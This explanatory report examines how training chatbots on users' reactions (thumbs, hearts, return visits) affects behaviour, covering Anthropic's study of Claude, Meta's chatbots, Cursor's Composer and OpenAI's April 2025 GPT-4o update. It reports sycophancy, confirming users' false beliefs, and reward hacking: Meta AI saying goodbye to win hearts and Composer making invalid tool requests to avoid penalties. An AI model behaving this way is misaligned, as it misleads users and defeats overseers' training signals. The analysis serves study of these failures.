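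The rates for severe potential are less certain. Opus 4.5's ratings of 50 conversations matched a person's 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. But 50 conversations, chosen to include many severe cases, can't show how often the model wrongly marks an ordinary conversation as severe. One such mistake in every 2,600 conversations would account for half of the reported cases of severe reality distortion. In a separate check, the first filter also missed cases, discarding about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential.

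### How users rated these conversations

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, but keeps conversations longer if users share them by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The second data set contains 563,612 of these shared conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up in 79.8% of them.

For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than this average. So did conversations in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's guidance. It was also low when users seemed to have taken on value judgments that weren't theirs, though the researchers had found no confirmed example to test the classifier for these cases.

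The low ratings after regretted actions partly reflect how the researchers found these cases. They looked for expressions of regret as one of the main signs, and people who say they regret following advice are unlikely to praise it. Someone who sent a message Claude wrote and was happy with the result wouldn't appear in this group, even if the message didn't fit their values.

Still, a developer who used a longer horizon, counting ratings given after users had acted, would penalize some of the scripts that users came to regret. This would do less about false beliefs, because most users who adopted them kept believing them and stayed satisfied.

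The transcripts suggest that much of this was Claude catering to what users wanted. Claude rarely invented false information. More often, users presented a suspicion or a grand claim about themselves and asked Claude to confirm it, and Claude did so emphatically. When users wanted help with value judgments or actions, they also usually asked for a verdict or a script and accepted what Claude gave them.

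The assistant may also have shaped some users. In most groups of conversations with reality distortion potential, the distortion grew over the conversation. Users treated each confirmation as proof and built a larger theory on it, such as a plot involving relatives, colleagues and intelligence agencies. But each transcript has only a final rating, so these data, like the flattery experiments, can't show whether the change in users raised that rating.

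### Other reasons for the higher ratings

Users rate individual replies from Claude, but Sharma and colleagues classified the whole conversation leading up to the rating. A user might spend an hour getting Claude to confirm a suspicion about a neighbor, then click thumbs-up because Claude wrote a clear letter to the landlord. The researchers also don't know how the same user would have rated a more careful reply, and people who ask for reassurance may rate replies more generously in general.

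Users also choose whether to rate. If pleased users were four times as likely to click as displeased ones, 80% of ratings would be positive even if only half of users were pleased. A gap in ratings between two kinds of conversation could therefore reflect who chooses to rate. For example, someone who feels let down by Claude during a crisis may close the window without rating, while a programmer whose code fails may click thumbs-down.

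The mix of topics is a less likely explanation, because Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across all topics. Timing could matter more, because the share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and disempowerment potential also became more common. Conversations with this potential therefore came disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall. The researchers compared them with the average for the whole study period, so timing alone could produce a gap of up to about four percentage points.

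The rise in disempowerment potential has several possible causes. It was sharpest around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months, which a new model alone wouldn't explain. Personal topics became more common among the rated conversations, though disempowerment potential also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more willing to discuss their troubles with Claude. Better models may also have failed at fewer coding tasks, so users had fewer failures to complain about and personal conversations became a larger share of what they rated.

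Sharma and colleagues also checked whether topics became more popular in months when conversations about them had more disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. This is weak evidence that users were drawn to such conversations, because any two quantities that both rise over 14 months will be correlated.

### Testing Anthropic's preference model

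A developer could train directly on thumbs-up clicks, but Anthropic's preference model, its term for a reward model, had a broader purpose. The company had trained it to favor replies that are helpful, honest and harmless. Sharma and colleagues tested whether it would also favor disempowering replies:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended with a request such as to confirm a claim or make a decision.
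2. The researchers kept 360 that were especially likely to draw disempowering replies from a model told to validate users and give them firm orders.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus 4.5 judged which of them supported disempowerment.
4. The preference model scored the replies, and the researchers selected the highest-scoring one from groups of different sizes.

The last step, which Shapira and colleagues also used, is called best-of-N selection, where N is the size of the group. A larger N imitates stronger training. For comparison, the researchers used one artificial scorer that always chose a disempowering reply when one was available and another that always avoided such replies.

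Suppose 40% of the replies to some prompt are disempowering. With N = 8, the first artificial scorer would select a disempowering reply with probability 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98%, and the second with probability 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. A scorer whose scores were unrelated to disempowerment would select one 40% of the time. Anthropic's preference model was most like this last scorer, since selecting with it barely changed the overall rate of disempowering replies.

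Based on the raw ratings, one would expect a clear rise. One possible reason for the difference is that the preference model was also trained to reward honesty and harmlessness, which may have offset people's liking for firm validation. Another is that the model compared replies to the same prompt, while the thumbs data compare different users with different problems. If generous raters or timing caused the higher ratings, the increase would disappear when replies to the same prompt are compared. The test can't show which reason is right because the preference model, not the users, scored the replies.

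The overall result also hides preferences on particular prompts. In one prompt, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten by early afternoon asks Claude to decide what they should do. The preference model gave a score of 0.838 to a reply that orders them to stop working and eat, and −0.139 to a reply that gives nearly the same advice but says the user knows their situation best. The judge classed only the first as disempowering, though many people would see nothing wrong with it. Sharma and colleagues found that the judge sometimes relied on such phrases alone, and sometimes classified replies differently for no apparent reason. Noise in the judge's classifications would make any real preference look weaker.

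Even taken at face value, the result gives limited reassurance, because training with a preference model that neither favors nor penalizes disempowering replies would leave them about as common as before. Sharma and colleagues suggest training preference models to account for people's longer-term empowerment.

Anthropic has also used rated conversations without treating the ratings as rewards. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy in 9% of conversations seeking guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back as when they didn't. For training, the company wrote artificial conversations with similar pushback and had another copy of Claude grade the replies against its written principles. It then tested new models by having them continue conversations, shared by users through the thumbs buttons,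 in which older models had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Much else had changed between the two models, so Anthropic couldn't say how much the new training data had contributed.

### Corrections that only users can supply

A developer who stopped learning from users' reactions would lose information that models can't easily supply on their own. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested this with written complaints and corrections. It responded to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, which had found that a strong model's revisions based on users' feedback were not necessarily better than answers it wrote from scratch.

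Don-Yehiya and colleagues started with good answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. A language model made four damaged versions of each answer by reversing cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, swapping a name or inverting a logical condition. In one example, removing a condition from a database command makes it delete every user instead of only inactive ones. A model then tried to improve each damaged answer, either with a simulated user's correction or with no feedback. The researchers also took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which users complained or asked for changes. The table shows how often the revised answer dealt with the problem, according to a stronger model.

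| Source of the problem | Model making the revision | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

These corrections contain much more information than a thumbs-down. In a smaller test, the simulated user said only that the answer was wrong, which raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points for Gemini and 10.3 for Qwen, about a third of the gain from a full correction.

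The researchers then examined the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge which of the two revisions was better, without showing it the feedback. With inserted errors, it chose the corrected answer 54.6% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had made the revisions and 80.9% when Qwen had. With real conversations, the figures were 34% and 54%. The judge tended to favor changes in style, which were more common in revisions made without feedback. Earlier research may therefore have underestimated the value of users' feedback because it relied on automatic judges that missed the improvements.

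The evidence is strongest for the inserted errors, where Don-Yehiya and colleagues knew the right answer. With real conversations, they measured whether the revision did what the user had asked, which favors the version that had seen the request. A revision that gave in to a mistaken user would also count as a success. They call this measure an approximation, and when a person checked a sample of its results, agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also revised individual answers and didn't train a model on the feedback, though they expect the benefit to carry over to training.

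The researchers removed feedback on matters of taste and all positive feedback before the test, so their results support learning from users who point out a faulty command or a wrong name. The results don't cover the thumbs-up a user gives when Claude confirms a suspicion about their partner that neither Claude nor the developer can check.

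## Meta's chatbots trained on users' reactions

Meta has trained publicly released chatbots on users' reactions and published the results, whereas Sharma and colleagues studied ratings of Claude without training a model on them. Han and colleagues rewarded Meta's assistant, Meta AI, for replies that seemed likely to receive a heart. Nie and colleagues spent more than a year making Meta's social chatbots more engaging, but decided against directly rewarding them for getting such reactions.

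### Choosing the heart

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test the link to satisfaction, they compared people's reactions on their first day with whether they were still using Meta AI in their second week. A rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. An 8% rise in the odds is small, since if half of users would otherwise have stayed, it would raise that share to about 52%.

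The analysis controlled for how many prompts people had sent on the first day, but someone who likes a chatbot will both leave hearts and come back. The link between hearts and return visits therefore doesn't show that writing replies to win more hearts makes people more likely to return.

The reward model learned from a million examples, each containing up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and the reply. Because hearts are so rare, the researchers raised the share of hearted replies in the training data to 10%. Given one hearted and one unhearted reply from later conversations, the model scored the hearted one higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts those versions had produced in live tests.

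The reward model predicted hearts well but was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. It also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward to correct for this.

### More hearts, less help

The researchers trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. In training, all three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, as predicted from annotators' choices, and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then assigned users at random to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

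| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts were still rare after the 28% rise, at about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The 9.7% rise is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though many came from the same people.

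Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%. These figures come from a reward model's scores, not from users, and the percentages mean little because the scale has no natural zero. The differences between the scores are easier to interpret. If the largest difference, 0.25 points, applied to every prompt, the reward model would predict that annotators prefer the version without hearts about 56% of the time.

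Most visibly, replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. This looks like catering, since people who came for company got warmer replies and rewarded them.

### Learning to say goodbye

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The reward model therefore gave farewells high scores, and the chatbot learned to write more of them. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts.

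The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye to people who weren't leaving. One user typed gibberish several times and got a farewell each time. In another high-scoring reply, the chatbot answered a greeting with "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." Users in the data had given hearts at the end of pleasant conversations, and the model copied the farewells even when there had been no such conversation.

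This is reward hacking with a horizon of one reply. Training rewarded each reply only for its own predicted chance of receiving a heart and ignored any later messages and hearts lost to an early goodbye. A reward for longer conversations would have encouraged the opposite behavior, like the clingy farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. Han and colleagues don't report whether conversations became shorter or fewer people returned, so the harm to longer use is inferred from the training objective and the chatbot's behavior.

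The goodbyes can explain only a small part of the rise in hearts. Even if the added goodbyes had still received hearts at twice the usual rate, their increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would have raised the overall rate of hearts by about 2%. Most of the 28% rise must have come from other changes, probably the warmer tone.

Han and colleagues dealt with the problem by limiting the weight on hearts. They also suggest, but haven't tried, rewarding hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is high. That would allow saying goodbye to someone who is leaving but discourage saying it in reply to a greeting.

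### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Nie and colleagues worked on the characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They built 15 versions of the underlying model, seven before the public launch and eight after it. According to the paper's abstract, the public releases came between July 2024 and April 2025.

The main reward came from paid annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Two other models predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and their predictions helped select replies for the training examples. Reinforcement learning then improved one reply at a time, keeping the earlier conversation fixed.

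Week-long live tests compared each public version with the one already in use. Breadth is the share of days on which a person used the characters, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the average amount of use, such as messages sent, among people who used them at all. The table also shows how often the reward model scored the new version's replies above the old one's, on prompts from users and from internal testers.

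| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

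The abstract reports gains in seven of the eight tests. In the paper's full results, which the table follows, breadth rose in every version except 8 and depth rose in every version except 12. Both gains were statistically significant only in versions 10, 11, 13 and 14. The abstract's best result for depth, 19.4%, came from version 13, but the paper's discussion of its successes highlights version 11, where the figure was 18.2%.

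Training on engaging replies doesn't explain all of the gains in engagement. Version 9 introduced images on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over text alone, about equal to that version's whole gain. In version 10, the characters began sending images unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main reason for its higher engagement. Losing casual users could also raise depth, which is measured only among people who use the characters. But this is unlikely to be the main explanation, because breadth rose in the versions with the largest gains in depth.

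### Version 12

On users' prompts, the reward model scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, the highest rate of any version. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model toward kinds of reply that the reward model couldn't score reliably. The live test revealed this because it measured what people did, whereas the reward model only predicted what annotators would prefer.

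Meta's developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and aim for about 60%. They write that versions 13 to 15 kept within the limit, but their own results show a rate of 68.1% for version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 also exceeded the limit. The gap between the win rates on users' prompts and on internal prompts is a better warning sign, because only version 12 did very well on the former and badly on the latter. Any such rule is still a guess, though, because only one of the eight releases clearly failed.

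The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on comparisons up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices in 72.5% of the September comparisons but only 57.5% of those from December, when guessing would give 50%. In a separate live test, training on prompts from the latest version's conversations produced 10.6% more depth than training on older prompts. These results don't show that anyone's preferences had changed, because paid annotators made the comparisons and the replies they compared came from changing models.

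### Why thumbs-up made a poor reward

Meta's models for predicting whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation mostly agreed with its main reward model about which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues decided against using these predictions as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, partly because of version 12 and partly because of biases in the feedback.

Users tend to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so a model trained on these clicks tends to give long answers instead of asking what someone meant. Users also tend to click at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. Han and colleagues had seen both effects in Meta AI, which asked fewer questions and said goodbye more often.

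Another bias comes from the kind of conversation. Romantic role-play and image generation get different mixes of positive and negative feedback, so a reward model can predict the feedback from the activity alone, regardless of the reply. It can also rely on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns. Relying on earlier satisfaction can't favor one reply over another while training compares replies to the same fixed conversation. If training covered whole conversations, though, it would reward early replies that lift the user's mood.

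Correcting the reward may not be enough to remove an unwanted habit. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues deleted all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them. The average reply still went from 0.2 emojis to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier turns. The researchers now also clean up the conversations used as prompts.

### Reward hacking in other live products

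In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a much faster cycle at the software company Cursor. The company turns programmers' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and can release a retrained version every five hours. In a live test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

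Composer also learned to exploit its reward in two ways. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from lowering its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting such requests as bad examples. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Meta AI, by contrast, asked fewer questions, also because of how its reward treated them.

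Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch in a live product, because people trying to finish their work notice when something goes wrong. This argument holds for broken tools and missing code, but it is weaker for influence on the users themselves. An edit can stay in the code because it is good, or because a programmer who has come to trust Composer no longer checks its work.

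Recommender systems have gone furthest in learning directly from users' behavior. *AIGQ* (2026) reports that retraining a search-suggestion model daily on users' clicks raised the click rate in a ten-day test at the Chinese shopping site Taobao. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender at Kuaishou, a platform with 400 million daily users. Training the recommender on viewing time, together with a new model design, increased the time people spent in Kuaishou's two apps by 0.467% and 0.741%.

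Kuaishou's reward compares how long someone watched a video with how long they had watched others of similar length. If the recommender made a person watch more of everything, new videos would score well at first, but the advantage would soon fade as the longer watch times entered their history. The reward therefore gives little lasting credit for making people heavier viewers in general, though it can still favor videos they watch for unusually long. The report argues that learning from real feedback avoids reward hacking because there is no reward model to exploit. Composer's broken requests are a counterexample, since the model exploited the way Cursor turned feedback into rewards.

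Like Meta, MiniMax has gone back to annotators for its social chatbots. Its paper *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* covers three years of work on the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye. Training on raw signals such as likes, number of turns or session length tended to make models produce "clickbait" or bland, average replies. The company now pays annotators to use the live product in place of ordinary users. It filters their reactions, discards those given to low-quality replies, and stops training when the model's output starts to become less varied.

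### Return visits as a target

Han and colleagues say they might train on retention in future, but warn that such long-term signals are hard to predict from a single reply. Slingshot AI has already used return visits to choose instructions for its mental-health chatbot, Ash. *SAGE* explains that the app records these visits automatically, whereas symptom surveys burden users, many of whom stop answering. The company also cites evidence that heavier users of Ash improved more on a standard depression questionnaire. Before comparing return visits, it rules out any instructions that do worse on its safety and sycophancy tests.

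This argument has the same gap as the one for hearts. People who feel better may keep using Ash because it is helping them. If so, an instruction that brings more people back won't necessarily make them feel better.

Conversation length is a riskier target. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient also predicted longer conversations. This may be because people who enjoy long chats are more likely to bring up romance. But if a chatbot's declarations of love keep some people talking, rewarding length would reinforce those declarations.

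### Whether users changed

Neither Meta paper reports measures of users' beliefs, preferences or dependence on the chatbots. Han and colleagues compared how often users gave heart reactions while each group was using a different version, so they couldn't tell whether a version received more hearts because its replies were warmer or because its users had become more generous with hearts. Their training didn't reward the model for later hearts, so any change in users would have been a side effect. Nie and colleagues' week-long tests could have favored a version that changed users if the change raised engagement within the week.

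People's judgments may depend on what they are used to. When MiniMax replaced the model behind a character, long-term users often rejected the new one, even when the company thought it was better. Some complained on social media or switched back. MiniMax gives no figures, and these users may only have wanted a familiar character to stay the same. The company eventually built a way to run tests on characters that users hadn't met.

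Meta could have used its existing groups to look for lasting changes. After the test, it could have given everyone the version trained without hearts and again compared how often each group gave hearts.

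## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

Nie and colleagues linked the bias they found in thumbs-up clicks to an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the model's training rewards, and it withdrew the update within days because the model was so sycophantic. The company then explained how it had trained and tested the update in more detail than developers usually give, but it did not publish a test of how much the clicks had contributed.

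### Four days in April

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday, April 27 | Late at night, changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the sycophancy |
| Monday, April 28 | Began returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours |
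| Later that week | Published a short explanation |
| Friday, May 2 | Published a longer one |

OpenAI wrote that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. The article describes users complaining that ChatGPT had told them they were geniuses. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that it "has potential".

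Some better-known cases from that year were more serious. ChatGPT told a mother in Maine that she could contact spirits from another dimension, and told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries date these cases to the spring and summer, when ChatGPT mostly ran other versions of GPT-4o or its successor, so an update that lasted a few days can't explain all of them.

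The April update became known inside OpenAI as HH. OpenAI replaced it with GG, a version from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG anyway because going back to an earlier version would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding.

### What had changed in training

In its short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In the longer post, OpenAI explained that it trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a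 reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI usually tests such adjustments separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial alone. As an invented example of how that can happen, suppose an honest reply starts with a reward 0.30 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance toward flattery by 0.12 points.

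| Changes included | Honest reply's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Any one | 0.18 |
| Any two | 0.06 |
| All three | −0.06 |

A team that tested each change separately would find that the honest reply scored higher every time. Afterwards, the team couldn't identify one change as the cause, because removing any one of the three would have prevented the problem.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that each change may have played a part. Isolating the effect of the thumbs reward would require training two versions of the model that differ only in whether that reward was used. Testing every combination of the three kinds of change would require eight versions. Neither post reports such a comparison. OpenAI also said that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

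Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite. They report that teams at OpenAI examined HH and found that training had put too much weight on conversations that users liked, but they don't describe the evidence for this. GG was already sycophantic before OpenAI added the new reward, so that reward can't explain all of the sycophancy. Users' ratings may still have contributed to GG's sycophancy, because OpenAI says it also teaches its models through signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down. GG may instead have learned to flatter from paid annotators.

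Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, guesses that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' clicks, much as Meta did with hearts, and that this reward was too easy to raise. He argues that when training uses several rewards, the model learns to raise the simplest one. For example, a compliment is easier to produce than a better proof. He also wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up, whereas the reasons for clicking thumbs-down are fairly obvious. OpenAI likewise says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But training only on thumbs-down would still teach a model to agree with users if they used the button to punish disagreement.

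### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI had four kinds of check, and each missed the problem for a different reason.

- **Fixed tests** of math, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, but none that OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.
- **Safety tests** mostly concerned people trying to misuse the model. They also covered questions about suicide and health, but not excessive agreement in ordinary conversations.
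- **Expert testers** thought that the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, some of them were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.
- **The A/B test** suggested that the users who tried the model liked it.

OpenAI had known about the risk of sycophancy before the update. Its published Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it. The company was also researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but hadn't yet made this work part of its launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

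The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Both accounts could be true if this discussion never reached the formal review.

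OpenAI had to weigh a few people's unease against good test scores and satisfied users. It chose to launch because of the users' reactions, and later said this was the wrong call. Lambert is sympathetic, since a company checks hundreds of signals before a release and researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. But OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up clicks and also used them as one of the measures in the A/B test, so the test wasn't an independent check. If users tend to reward flattery, a model that learned flattery from their clicks will also score well on a test that counts those clicks.

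The test users liked HH, but many people complained about it within two days. One possible reason is that a single compliment is pleasant, and it takes several conversations to notice that every idea gets the same praise. Another is that the complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, who may not be typical. Lambert asks whether HH might have been the better assistant for most purposes, and bad mainly for personal reflection and debate. OpenAI's figures from the test would help to answer this, but neither of its posts includes them.

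### The A/B test as a second round of selection

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the April update, picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested those with some of ChatGPT's users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one version, HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI therefore used people's reactions both as a reward during training and to choose which version to release.

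People come back to a chatbot that solves their problems. They may also come back to one that agrees with them, ends every answer with another question, sounds like a friend, or hides uncertainty that might have led them to try a competitor. A test that counts return visits rewards all of these equally. Any update to a language model also changes many behaviors unintentionally, so some candidate versions will have more of these traits than others. It is also much easier to make a model more agreeable than to make it more helpful.

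Suppose that five finalists differ in how often users return, for two unrelated reasons. Differences in helpfulness change the return rate by a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and differences in flattery change it by 1 point. If the company releases the version with the highest return rate, the average gain from each trait is

1.16 × σ_trait² / √(σ_help² + σ_flattery²).

Here σ is the standard deviation due to a trait, and 1.16 is how many standard deviations the best of five candidates is above the average, assuming the differences follow a bell curve. The company gains 0.26 points from helpfulness and 1.04 from flattery. Flattery varies twice as much as helpfulness but adds four times as many points, because the formula squares each trait's standard deviation.

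This suggests that OpenAI's earlier screening could have made the problem worse. Finalists that all scored well on intelligence tests are probably more alike in intelligence than the full set of candidates. More of the difference in their return visits will then come from traits that nobody tested, which in April included sycophancy. A company can avoid this by first measuring sycophancy and ruling out the most sycophantic candidates, as Slingshot AI does before it compares return visits to its mental-health chatbot.

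The A/B test may have had only a small effect on how sycophantic the released model was. Choosing one of five versions provides at most about 2.3 bits of information, far less than a model learns from millions of ratings. Training had also made HH sycophantic before the test began. If OpenAI trained all the finalists on the new reward, they may all have been too flattering, and the choice between them would have mattered little. The employees' accounts don't show whether it did. The test's influence on the decision to release HH is much clearer, because OpenAI says that users' positive reactions outweighed the testers' doubts.

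OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Lambert says the people who train models' behavior at leading companies told him they weren't thinking about retention at all, and he thinks the episode was a mistake, not a deliberate attempt to hook users. He may well be right about the trainers' intentions, but a release decision can favor retention even if no trainer aims for it. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team in charge of ChatGPT.

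The reported test results also raise doubts about the first remedy OpenAI proposed, giving much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. HH did well both on thumbs-up ratings and on whether users returned the next day, which is a longer-term measure. Measuring satisfaction over weeks or months might have revealed that people got tired of the flattery, but it would not address the problem of users who stayed satisfied because the flattery had influenced them.

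### Catering or shaping

Catering to users' existing preferences is enough to explain most of what happened. People who already liked agreement would have rated HH's replies highly the first time they read them. Nothing in OpenAI's description of its training suggests that it rewarded replies for making users rate later replies more generously.

The return visits are more ambiguous. Someone might go back to HH because they had enjoyed talking to it, or because after a few days they had begun to depend on its approval. It would help to know when the higher ratings appeared. HH's ratings advantage should have been there from the first conversation if it only catered to people, but should have grown as they used it more if it also changed them. The novelty of a new version could hide some of that growth.

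The rollback gave OpenAI another way to check whether HH had changed how people judged a chatbot. Everyone went back to GG in the same week, but the people given HH in the A/B test had used it for longer than everyone else. OpenAI could have compared how these people and the test's comparison group rated GG's replies when GG disagreed with them. Lower ratings from the people who had used HH longer would suggest that it had changed their judgment. OpenAI would have had to repeat the comparison some weeks later, because an ordinary reply might at first seem cold just by contrast with days of flattery. The difference might also have been too small to detect, since even the comparison group had used HH for a few days.

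Other evidence suggests that ChatGPT affected some people deeply, but it reveals little about what training rewarded because it doesn't show that these effects led people to give better ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified almost 50 people who had a mental health crisis while they were talking with ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine ended up in the hospital. The reporters were looking for such cases, and these people's beliefs may also have changed for other reasons. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had earlier followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

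In August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. Their reaction could mean that GPT-4o had made them attached to it, or that they had always wanted a warm chatbot and had finally found one.

### New launch rules and later models

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measure or testers' judgment. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Under these rules, the Model Behavior team's doubts could have stopped the launch of HH.

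OpenAI published its first results three months later. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored the model's replies for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward. The fixed test in the table used messages resembling real ones that could draw a bad reply. The last column comes from early A/B tests with users.

| Model | Sycophancy on a fixed test (lower is better) | Change in how often it occurred with users |
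|---|---|---|
| Latest GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paying users |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 | – |

By OpenAI's account, its A/B tests in April lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. By August, it was using such tests to measure the model's behavior as well as how much people liked it. The results are less informative than they look because they use that summer's GPT-4o as the baseline rather than HH, and because a 69% fall doesn't show how common sycophancy was to begin with. If OpenAI used similar graders for training and for the tests, some of the improvement may also come from the model learning to avoid what those graders detect. The penalty for agreement that Shapira and colleagues later proposed would have the same weakness.

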